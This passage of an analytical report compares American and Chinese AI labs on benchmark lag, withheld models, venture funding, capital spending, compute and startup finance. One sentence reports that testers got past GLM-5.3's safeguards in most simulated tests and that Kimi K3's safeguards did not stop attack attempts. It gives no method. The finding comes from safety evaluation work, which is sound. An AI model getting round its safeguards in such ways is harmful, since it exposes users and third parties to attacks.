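- Some of the private tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles expose some questions when they test closed models through their developers' services. Either could have raised closed models' scores.
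- All three tests in the reasoning category are private. Open models might simply be worse at reasoning.
- Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass a mark early by luck.

All of these would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 also made the first decisions about which gaps to count, although the researchers overruled it in several cases. However, they speculate that the gap in real work is even larger than on private tests, because the big closed labs have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models.

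Poor hosting can also make an open model look worse than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the developer's own service in China and use an outside host that promises not to keep the data. If that host has set up the model badly, the score drops. Testers can compare several hosts, but small faults are hard to detect. This problem affects private tests most, so it could explain part of the difference between private and public results. The gap is probably larger on private tests than on public ones, but it may be less than twice as large.

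To check a new claim for these problems, a reader can find out who chose the test, who ran it, whether the questions were public and who hosted the model. They can also look for results on the task they care about. Even better, a company choosing a model can test the candidates on its own past work, which no lab can have trained for.

### Models that American labs hold back

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models far more powerful than anything the two companies have released. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

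The article's sources are anonymous, and it has no scores to calculate a lag from. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. In their replies, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed that the models exist. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

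According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Selected organizations got it on April 7, and the public got Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on June 9. A comparison based on public releases therefore counts this level of ability from three and a half months after Anthropic's staff could use it.

Such delays are not new. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, compared with 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, assuming Mythos finished training in mid-February. So unreleased models don't explain why the public gap has narrowed over the years, though they do make the gap between the labs larger than it looks. If Anthropic had waited 114 days to release the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, the 93-day lag Raschka measured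 would become nearly seven months, minus however long Moonshot had kept its own model before releasing it.

In July, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their next models. Later events partly support this, since even Kimi K3.1 Pro did not overtake Fable 5.1, one of the models held back in July.

If American labs stopped releasing their best models, the public comparison would become seriously misleading. Chinese labs could catch up with the best public models, which would no longer be improving, while falling further behind the ones OpenAI and Anthropic kept internal. A business choosing a product would still be right to compare public models, since it can't buy the others, but a government would need to know about the internal ones.

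### Do Chinese labs hold models back?

Chinese labs do hold back new models or their weights, at least briefly. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after it began selling access.

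These delays are short compared with the months that Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public. They also cover only the time after each announcement. Outsiders don't know how long the labs had already been using the finished models internally, so a Chinese lab could have a much stronger unreleased model.

Chinese labs may have less reason to delay releases, however. American labs do so partly to test and strengthen their safeguards, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the gap. Chinese labs appear to do less of this work. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, and UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

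### The case that China has caught up

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took the opposite view in a July 2026 report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had disproved the common belief that the best Chinese models trail US models by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

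The gap on the Artificial Analysis index was small, at five to seven weeks. The Flanders-China article relies on that index, but its headline puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Fedasiuk's description was close to accurate for coding and everyday office tasks, which have a large weight in the index. But the old figure of six to eight months fits the later results in cybersecurity and visual reasoning almost exactly, and it is about right for advanced mathematics.

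Fedasiuk also made an argument that depends less on the exact lag. If Chinese models keep improving, he told the Washington Post in an article carried by The Nightly (2026), "The race will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it." A country needs enough chips and data centers to run a good model for everyone who wants it, and he expects the rivalry to shift toward building that infrastructure worldwide. He thinks American export controls have failed to stop China from developing strong models but do slow their spread. Moonshot soon became an example when it stopped accepting new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because it needed its computing capacity for existing customers.

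## How to count the venture capital

Yap relies on BCG for his claim that Chinese startups raised "barely a tenth" as much venture capital as American ones. In other published figures, the American total ranges from 4 to 110 times the Chinese total, depending on the period and what counts as AI.

### Where the tenth comes from

*The Great Divide* (Lang, Duranton and colleagues, 2026), the BCG report of June 30, refers readers to a chart headed "The US Leads in Capital Deployment for AI". Yap presumably found the ratio there. The report's text gives no Chinese total to compare with the $380 billion for American startups since 2023, but a tenth of that would be $38 billion.

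Government funds are a major source of capital for Chinese startups, so it matters whether the tenth includes them. According to the method note, Lang and colleagues scored each country on capital by counting the AI share of venture funds' investments from 2019 to 2026, and for China they added government venture funds devoted to AI. But the $380 billion covers a period that starts four years later, and they don't say whether the chart uses the same data, so it's unclear whether the tenth includes government funds.

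### Other counts

Three other organizations publish totals for both countries. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts venture investment in AI firms in *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Stanford HAI counts private investment in AI more broadly. The accounting firm KPMG reports each quarter on venture investment in all industries. The $267 billion and $20 billion that Yap took from Breakingviews match the totals in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026), and *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) covers the following quarter.

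| Source | Period | What it counts | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, as cited by Yap | Since 2023 | AI-related venture capital | About $380 billion | Not in the text | About 10 to 1 |
| OECD | 2025 | Venture capital in AI firms | $194 billion | $13.9 billion | 14 to 1 |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | Private investment in AI companies | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Stanford HAI | 2025 | The same, generative AI only | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 to 1 |
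| KPMG | First quarter of 2026 | All venture capital | $267.2 billion | $19.7 billion | 13.6 to 1 |
| KPMG | Second quarter of 2026 | All venture capital | $144.9 billion | $35.1 billion | 4.1 to 1 |

Yap's quarterly comparison was out of date when Fortune published it. KPMG had released the second-quarter figures twelve weeks earlier, on July 15, and they show a much smaller gap. Chinese startups had their best quarter in four and a half years, while the American total fell by almost half because the first quarter had included a $122 billion round for OpenAI. Across both quarters, American startups raised about 7.5 times as much as Chinese ones.

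The 4 to 1 ratio counts only venture capital, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese companies had nearly caught up financially. The American total excludes the $75 billion that SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in the first quarter, raised on the stock market in June. The Chinese total excludes the money that Z.ai and MiniMax raised in their January listings.

### Which companies count as AI

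For 2025, the OECD's ratio of US to Chinese investment is 14 to 1, while Stanford HAI's is 23 to 1. Their totals for China are similar, at $13.9 billion and $12.4 billion respectively. Most of the difference comes from the United States, where Stanford HAI counts $92 billion more.

Part of the reason is that the two sources count different kinds of investment. Stanford HAI uses data from the research firm Quid that covers both private equity and venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The OECD counts only venture capital. It also identifies AI companies differently, by combining the industry categories of Preqin, a financial data firm, with an automated search for AI-related keywords in company descriptions.

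Definitions differ even more for generative AI, the category that matters most for a comparison of language models. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts $170.9 billion of private investment in generative AI worldwide, while the OECD counts only $35.3 billion. The OECD's figure is smaller than the $40 billion round that OpenAI announced that year, so the OECD must have put at least some of that money in another category or another year. The ratio of 111 to 1 in the table is based on Stanford HAI's definition, and the OECD's could give a very different ratio.

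Self-driving cars are another borderline case. KPMG lists the $16 billion that Waymo raised in the first quarter of 2026 among the large AI deals. That round was four-fifths as large as all the venture capital invested in China that quarter, and it has very little to do with whether Chinese labs can match American language models.

### Corporate investors

American technology companies invest heavily in startups that build AI models. Chinese technology companies also invest in some, but Alibaba and ByteDance develop their own models as well. Venture capital totals therefore include a large company's investment in an outside lab but exclude what it spends on its own researchers.

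Startups raised $331 billion worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG, including $273 billion in rounds with at least one corporate investor. The $273 billion includes money from the other investors in those rounds, so corporate investors contributed less than that. But their share can't have been trivial, since the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank has invested more than $60 billion in OpenAI alone, as Lang and colleagues report.

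Venture totals also include deals in which the same American companies are investors, suppliers and customers of one another. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's chips, the venture total rises by $10 billion, but the chipmaker gets the cash back as revenue. The funding is real, since the lab receives the chips, but it is closer to a supplier's discount given in exchange for shares than to $10 billion of new money entering the industry.

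The funding gap also depends on whether investment is counted by the investor's country or the firm's. American AI firms attract a lot of foreign money, whereas Chinese investors spent more on AI than Chinese AI firms received. By the OECD's count, American investors put $124 billion into AI firms worldwide in 2025 and Chinese investors put in $17.2 billion, a ratio of only 7 to 1. The ratio is rough because the OECD couldn't identify the investors' country for about $36 billion, but it suggests that China's funding gap is partly a failure to attract foreign capital.

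### State money

Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment Stanford HAI counts in China from 2013 to 2025. Spread evenly over the 24 years, the state money would be nearly $8 billion a year. Adding that to the Chinese total for 2025 would cut Stanford HAI's ratio of US to Chinese private investment from 23 to about 14.

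This is only an illustration, because the funds surely didn't invest evenly. The sum might also count some money twice, because venture databases record whole funding rounds, which can include government investors. Much of the money also went to companies that don't train large models, so the total is weak evidence about the labs in Yap's argument.

Deal records allow a rough test of whether BCG's one-tenth figure includes state funds. Crowdfund Insider's *China's AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors* (2026) reports figures from PitchBook, the database that both KPMG and BCG use. Chinese AI companies raised $7.8 billion in 2023, and they received 20.5% of all Chinese venture investment in 2024 and 19.6% in 2025. KPMG's totals for Chinese venture investment are about $52 billion for each of those two years, so AI companies raised between $10 billion and $11 billion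 a year. The three-year total is about $29 billion, a thirteenth of $380 billion.

KPMG's lists of the largest rounds add another $18 billion for the first half of 2026. If BCG counted funding into the spring, its total could have reached $38 billion without any extra state money.

BCG's American total looks too small for a count that runs so late. The OECD's $194 billion for 2025 and the $172 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised in the first quarter of 2026 add up to $366 billion. That would leave $14 billion for 2023 and 2024 combined, which is far too little. Either BCG's count stops before those three rounds, or it leaves out much of the money in them, perhaps because it includes only what venture funds invested. Both explanations would also shrink the Chinese total, and then BCG might have had to include state funds to reach $38 billion. Alternatively, Yap may have used "barely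 a tenth" loosely for something nearer a thirteenth. The published figures are consistent with each of these explanations.

### Undisclosed rounds and late additions

Some companies announce a funding round without giving its size. Stanford HAI lists 324 such rounds in 2025, out of 5,505 worldwide. At the OECD's median of $5 million per AI deal, they would add about $1.6 billion to a world total of $345 billion. Even if all of them were Chinese, Stanford HAI's ratio would only fall from 23 to about 20. A few very large Chinese rounds among them could lower the ratio much more, but the size of a billion-dollar round is hard to keep secret.

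The OECD warns that databases also add deals late, particularly small ones. The most recent period is therefore always the least complete. The effect on the largest totals seems small. KPMG raised its worldwide figure for the first quarter from $330.9 billion in its April edition to $332.9 billion in its July edition.

The choice of database can matter far more. Yicai Global's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) cites the Chinese data provider ITjuzi, which counts more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) of AI funding in the first half of 2026. KPMG counts $54.8 billion for Chinese startups in all industries over the same six months. Together, these figures would mean AI received over four-fifths of Chinese venture capital, compared with a fifth in 2025. AI's share did rise in 2026, but ITjuzi probably also uses a much broader definition of AI or of funding. With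 ITjuzi's figure, the ratio of American to Chinese AI funding for the half-year would be at most 9 to 1, even if all American venture capital had gone to AI.

### The choice of years

The ratio of US to Chinese funding depends largely on the starting year, because the gap has grown so quickly. Stanford HAI's totals for 2013 to 2025 are $757.3 billion for the US and $131.8 billion for China, a ratio of less than 6 to 1. AI Frontiers' *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* gives $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion for 2024, or about 12 to 1. Subtracting 2024 and 2025 from Stanford's totals leaves a ratio of only about 3 to 1 for 2013 to 2023.

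Both countries contributed to the change. American investment rose by 160% in 2025 alone. In China, AI venture investment fell by two-thirds between 2021 and 2023, from $23.3 billion to $7.8 billion according to PitchBook, just as the success of ChatGPT was drawing investors to American labs.

Counting venture capital over a long period makes China look better funded, but it is a poor measure of the money behind today's models. From 2012 to 2022, transport and self-driving vehicle companies attracted more AI venture capital than any other industry, according to the OECD. BCG starts its count in 2023, which at least covers the years when investors were funding large language models.

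### Taking out three companies

A few American companies account for much of the national gap. *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026, two-thirds of AI venture capital worldwide. All Chinese AI startups together raised about $16 billion. Lee warns that the two figures come from datasets with different methods. The Chinese figure has the same problem as ITjuzi's, because it is 82% of KPMG's total for all Chinese startups that quarter.

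Measuring the effect of the three companies within one dataset is safer. KPMG counts $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. Without them, American venture investment in the first quarter falls from $267.2 billion to $95.2 billion, and its ratio to China's $19.7 billion falls from 13.6 to 4.8.

This covers all industries, because KPMG doesn't publish an AI total for each country. For AI alone, Lee's figures give an upper limit on the ratio of American to Chinese funding. Startups other than the big three raised $83.5 billion worldwide, about five times as much as Chinese AI startups. The true ratio must be lower, since several European companies raised over a billion dollars each that quarter. However, this calculation mixes the two datasets.

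But the comparison is unfair if it removes the leading labs from only one country. The table below separates out the largest funding rounds raised by model developers in both countries, using KPMG's figures for the first half of 2026. The American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Chinese ones are DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot.

| First half of 2026 | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
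| All venture investment | $412 billion | $55 billion | 7.5 to 1 |
| Largest rounds of model developers | $237 billion | $13 billion | 18 to 1 |
| Everything else | $175 billion | $42 billion | 4.2 to 1 |

The boundary between model developers and "everything else" is a little arbitrary. ByteDance's $3 billion round is under "everything else" because ByteDance is mainly a social media company. The $12 billion raised by Project Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is also there. Moving both wouldn't change the comparison much. American startups in general have about four times as much venture money as Chinese ones, and the ratio for model developers is much higher. The national ratio averages the two, and it swings from quarter to quarter depending on whether OpenAI or Anthropic closes a round.

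### Why a country is not a lab

Yap uses a national ratio to explain the position of particular startups. National totals can't show how one lab's funding compares with another's, but a reader of his column could easily conclude that a Chinese lab has about a tenth of its American rival's money.

A country's venture capital total depends on how many companies raise money as well as how much each one raises. According to Stanford HAI, 1,953 American AI companies received funding for the first time in 2025, compared with 161 Chinese ones. With twelve times as many newly funded companies, the US would raise far more in total even if every company raised the same amount.

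Ordinary Chinese and US startups may raise similar amounts. KPMG doesn't publish typical deal sizes for China alone, but in early 2026 the median round for startups at the latest stage was $22.4 million in Asia and $20 million worldwide. The best-funded companies differ far more. In the rounds that KPMG lists for the first half of 2026, Anthropic raised $95 billion, 35 times as much as Moonshot's $2.7 billion and 13 times as much as DeepSeek raised. DeepSeek first raised outside money after March, so a count ending that month would show none for it.

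Venture funding is also a poor measure of what a given model cost, because labs raise money in advance. Moonshot raised $2 billion in the second quarter and announced Kimi K3 only two weeks after the quarter ended, so most of that money will have gone to later models or to serving customers. The same is true of Anthropic's $65 billion round.

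## Spending outside venture capital and the compute it buys

Google, like Alibaba and ByteDance, can pay for its models with earnings from its other businesses, and venture capital totals don't include that spending. BCG puts the research and development spending of America's big technology companies at more than $300 billion in 2024 alone, not far below the $380 billion that American AI startups have raised from venture investors since 2023. Only part of the $300 billion went to AI.

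ByteDance is the clearest Chinese example of spending outside venture capital. It made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot together raised about $13 billion in their largest funding rounds over the same six months. ByteDance can also borrow on a scale that no Chinese startup can. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) reports that banks offered so much money that the company increased the size of the loan.

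### Capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026

Capital expenditure is the easiest part of this spending to compare, because listed companies publish it every quarter. (ByteDance isn't listed, so its figures come from press reports.) BCG puts 2025 capital expenditure at more than $400 billion for the top American technology companies and $63 billion for the Chinese ones. The American investment firm Capital Group gives $425 billion and $57 billion in *Artificial intelligence U.S. vs. China*. By these figures, the American companies spent between 6 and 7.5 times as much. The gap in AI venture funding that year was much larger, at 14 or 23 to 1 depending on the source.

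For 2026, Capital Group forecast at the end of July that American companies would spend $791 billion and Chinese companies $118 billion. Both numbers now look low. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, adds up the plans that five American companies had published by late October:

- Amazon: $220 billion
- Alphabet, Google's parent: up to $205 billion
- Microsoft: about $170 billion
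- Meta: up to $145 billion
- SpaceX, which includes xAI: up to $88 billion

The total is $828 billion.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu will have spent about 460 billion yuan, or $69 billion, in 2026 if the fourth quarter is like the third. They spent 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter, according to Lee, and the company figures in Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* add up to 131.9 billion for the second. In the third quarter, Alibaba spent 50.5 billion, according to 饶 (2026) in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, and Tencent spent 81.4 billion, according to 郑 (2026) in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*. Those two alone matched the second-quarter total for all three.

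ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending budget by at least 25% in the spring (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*), and a later Bloomberg report put its plans at up to $70 billion. Adding that figure brings the Chinese total to about $139 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's expects $140 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's summary of its report. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Moody's cites the same Bloomberg report about ByteDance.

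| Estimate | Year | US | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 2025 | Over $400 billion | $63 billion | Over 6 to 1 |
| Capital Group | 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 to 1 |
| Capital Group, July forecast | 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 to 1 |
| Moody's | 2026 | Over $785 billion | About $140 billion | 5.6 to 1 |
| Company plans and results to November | 2026 | Up to $828 billion | About $139 billion | 6 to 1 |

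On Capital Group's figures, Chinese spending doubles in 2026 while American spending rises by 86%, but the gap still grows from $368 billion to $673 billion. Moody's expects the Chinese companies to spend $165 billion in 2027 and the American ones close to $1 trillion, so the American companies would still spend about six times as much.

Forecasts of Chinese spending go out of date quickly. In late 2025 Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest a little over $70 billion in AI in 2026. That is half the current estimate for capital expenditure, although Goldman counted only AI-related spending.

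Capital expenditure includes more than compute. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but only $51.1 billion of it was for its cloud business (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Tencent's figure covers land and office parks as well as data centers (东方财富网, *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期*, 2026). Capital expenditure also leaves out rented compute, which matters for China because its companies rent data center capacity abroad. The spending on those chips appears in the accounts of the data center's owner.

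### The strain on Alibaba

Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Its capital expenditure was 118 billion yuan in two quarters of 2026, nearly a third of that sum.

This has cost the company more cash than its businesses bring in. Alibaba's free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. Alibaba (2026) reported a shortfall of 46.6 billion yuan the following year and attributed the change to cloud infrastructure and to quick commerce, its push into very fast deliveries, so AI was only part of the cause. In the June quarter the shortfall was another 44.7 billion yuan, which Alibaba (2026) attributed mainly to cloud infrastructure.

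Alibaba's net profit fell by 75% in the same quarter, and BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) linked the fall to AI spending in its headline. Soon afterwards, the company sold new shares for HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion) and said all of the money would go into AI.

One quarter later, Alibaba's profit had tripled to 64.5 billion yuan, largely because its investments in other companies had gained value. It still had a cash shortfall of 34.5 billion yuan, and the division that develops and runs its models lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion.

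Cash flow is a better measure of this kind of strain than profit, because a company pays for a chip at once but spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, doesn't expect the company's cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

Alibaba isn't about to run out of money. It had 474.5 billion yuan ($69.9 billion) in cash and similar investments at the end of June, and its cloud revenue grew by 53% in the September quarter. Wu said the company might scale back its long-term plans for building compute, but he gave changes in governments' computing policies as the reason.

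American companies are under strain too. Of the five in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all but Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Google's was negative $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine. Google still spent $51.4 billion that quarter, so it spends about as much in two weeks as Alibaba does in three months.

ByteDance's net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to about 16.7% in the first half of 2026 as it spent more on AI, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026).

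### Government money

Chinese government guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital by the end of 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. This is the largest figure for Chinese state funding but also the least useful, because it covers 2,178 funds across all industries, including some that build public infrastructure, and it counts money that backers have promised but may not have paid in yet.

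Guidance funds put nearly a quarter of their capital into AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. Stanford HAI cites an estimate of $184 billion for the actual investment. That is a third less than the same share of the 7.7 trillion yuan, which would be about $270 billion.

Venture totals probably already include much of the national funds' money, because these funds rarely pick companies themselves. They pass money to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private venture firms often run. According to Wang, state-owned capital supplied 82% of the new money in Chinese venture funds in 2024.

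The Chinese government's oldest special-purpose fund, known as the Big Fund, supports chipmakers and their suppliers. It started with 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, and the government added 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The fund doesn't pay for models, but Chinese labs may come to depend on the chips it helps to develop.

In January 2025 two ministries established a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It invests in young companies that supply compute and data or that use AI, especially in robots and self-driving cars. A general venture fund of 100 billion yuan followed within a year. Its regional branches have signed more than 25 deals, in quantum technology and medicines as well as AI.

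The biggest proposal is a national network of AI data centers that would cost about 2 trillion yuan over five years. Lee says only that the authorities were reportedly considering it, so it is too early to count. Spread evenly, the money would add about $60 billion a year to the $139 billion from companies. At 2026 levels, that would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese spending from 6 to about 4.

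The US government also spends money on AI. Lee cites figures from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, showing that federal AI contracts had received about $7.2 billion by March 2026. That is close to the size of China's national AI fund, but the two are hard to compare because the contracts buy goods and services while the fund takes shares in companies. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided more for chipmaking, $52.7 billion, which is roughly the size of the Big Fund's third phase.

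| Sum | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 trillion yuan | Chinese guidance funds, all industries | Committed, not necessarily paid in |
| $184 billion | Guidance fund investment in AI companies, 2000 to 2023 | Spent, by one estimate |
| 687 billion yuan | Big Fund for chips, three phases | Size of the fund, partly invested |
| 60 billion yuan | National AI fund | Size of the fund |
| 2 trillion yuan | Chinese AI data centers | Reportedly under consideration |
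| $7.2 billion | US federal AI contracts | Allocated by March 2026 |
| 380 billion yuan | Alibaba's three-year plan | Announced; 118 billion yuan of capital expenditure in two quarters of 2026 |

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate as a $500 billion data center venture. OpenAI has since moved toward renting capacity instead of owning it, according to BCG. Counting the whole $500 billion as American spending would be a mistake, as it would be to count China's 2 trillion yuan that way.

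### How much compute each side has

Exponential View, a technology research group, estimates that the US has eight times as much AI computing power as China, according to a footnote in a BCG report. The estimate measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that many labs have used to train models. To add up different kinds of chips, it counts a chip with half an H100's performance as half a unit.

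The gap is much smaller in data center capacity, where the US has less than twice as much as China. At the end of 2025, BCG put the US at more than 50 gigawatts and China at 31. The International Energy Agency's figures, which Moody's uses, are 52 and 28.

The eight-to-one estimate is a better measure for AI than total data center capacity in gigawatts, though it is less certain. Total capacity includes many data centers that run websites, payment systems and company databases on ordinary processors. Even among AI data centers, one full of older chips can use as much electricity as one full of new chips and do far less work. BCG used total capacity for its scoring because it found no internationally comparable public data on AI capacity alone.

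Wang reports that many of the data centers from China's building boom have stood idle since 2023 or run at only 20 to 30% of capacity, so total capacity overstates how much compute is in use.

The International Energy Agency expects the US to have 100 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and China 67. The American lead would grow from 24 gigawatts to 33, but the ratio of US to Chinese capacity would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

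The US has 8 times as much compute as China, which is close to what one would expect from its capital expenditure, at 6 or 7 times China's. The match is loose, because a country's stock of chips depends on several years of spending, some of which was not for AI.

For individual labs the gap can be much wider. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, or more than 20 times their average, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI spent even more.

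The comparison can't be extended to every Chinese developer, because MiniMax and Zhipu are startups, while ByteDance has up to $70 billion to spend in 2026. The comparison is also in money, so it gives the gap in computing only if the three companies being compared paid similar prices.

### What a dollar buys in each country

Prices matter mainly because of chips. Chinese companies face restrictions from their own government as well as American export rules. BCG notes that the Chinese government has not allowed ByteDance and other large companies to use high-end chips that the US was willing to export, and that it requires state-funded data centers to use domestic chips.

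The equipment Chinese companies can buy is expensive. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that equipment prices were high in 2026 and would stay high in 2027, and that he expected them to fall sharply in 2028. Alibaba cited rising chip component prices as one reason for the 60% increase in its capital expenditure, so part of the increase bought no additional compute. American companies probably face some of the same price increases, but Chinese companies also have to turn to domestic chips, which Moody's says are still behind Nvidia's.

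Because of this disadvantage, money spent on domestic chips is less effective for training a new model than for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Lau said that Chinese chips can handle inference because Tencent's models are efficient. Training is harder, and he warned that Tencent's next model might take longer because less advanced compute was available. This difference will matter more in 2027. According to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026), the three companies are moving part of the money they had planned to spend on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives.

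Moody's says that data center facilities and cooling cost significantly less per megawatt in China than in the US, and that local governments help with land, tax breaks and faster approvals. But the savings are limited because most of the money goes to equipment. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter was for servers and networking equipment, and 35% was for data centers. A Chinese company with the same mix that paid half as much for its buildings would save about 18% of the total. Even if its buildings were free, each dollar would buy only about one and a half times as much equipment, which would narrow a 6 to 1 gap in spending to a gap of about 4 to 1 in equipment.

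Electricity is another Chinese advantage. Capital Group says that inexpensive electricity and labor help Chinese companies keep their AI prices low, but gives no figures. BCG adds that energy shortages have delayed data center projects in the US. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running chips, so the saving doesn't appear in capital expenditure. Some of the saving may also disappear if the chips need more electricity for the same work.

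The clearest price difference is in researchers' pay. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek pays junior researchers 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, with 14 monthly payments a year, for an annual total of between $100,000 and $200,000. A lab in China could therefore hire roughly two or three junior researchers for the price of one in the US.

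Epoch AI finds that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. A lab's budget depends on the unadjusted salaries, but the adjusted gap matters more to researchers deciding where to work and helps explain why many Chinese researchers who go to the US stay there.

Chinese labs get more for their money than US labs when they pay for staff, buildings and electricity, but less when they buy chips for training. If a lab is short of compute, cheaper researchers help only if they can find ways to use less of it.

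### Which ratio to use

| Measure | US to China | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| AI venture capital since 2023 | About 10 to 1 | How much do investors put into each country's startups? |
| Capital expenditure, 2026 | About 6 to 1 | Which country's big companies are building more? |
| Data center capacity, end of 2025 | 1.6 or 1.9 to 1 | Who has the sites and electricity for more computing? |
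| AI computing power | 8 to 1 | How much AI could each country train and run? |
| Compute spending, Anthropic against MiniMax and Zhipu combined, 2025 | Over 10 to 1 | What are startups up against when they compete with a leading lab? |
| Junior researchers' pay | About 2 or 3 to 1 | How much does a similar team cost? |

Yap's argument is about startups that train their own models, so the comparison of compute spending fits it best. On that measure, his "barely a tenth" overstates what MiniMax and Zhipu spent, because their combined compute budget was less than a tenth of Anthropic's. For Alibaba or ByteDance, capital expenditure is the better starting point. For a government that wants to know how widely China could use AI, the relevant measure is national computing power.

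## How DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax pay for their models

All four startups still depend on investors' money. In the first seven months of 2026, DeepSeek's revenue was 4% of what it spent on chips and servers. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot have raised money privately and plan to list in 2027.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, refused outside money for years and paid for the lab through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He became open to outside investment in April 2026. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) cites reports of a $10 billion valuation in mid-April and of $45 billion to $50 billion by May 6.

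DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June, raising 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, according to 黄 (2026), in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* ("DeepSeek, Rushing to IPO, Isn't Short of Money"). The terms were unusual, according to Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, invested the most, 20 billion yuan. Commercial investors such as Tencent, the online retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL got no votes and can't sell their shares for five years. Neither restriction applies to a state AI fund that also invested.

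Liang could probably have kept funding the research himself. Some reports say he raised money mainly to keep his staff, because rivals were offering DeepSeek's researchers stock options. Options are easier to value when outside investors have put a price on the company.

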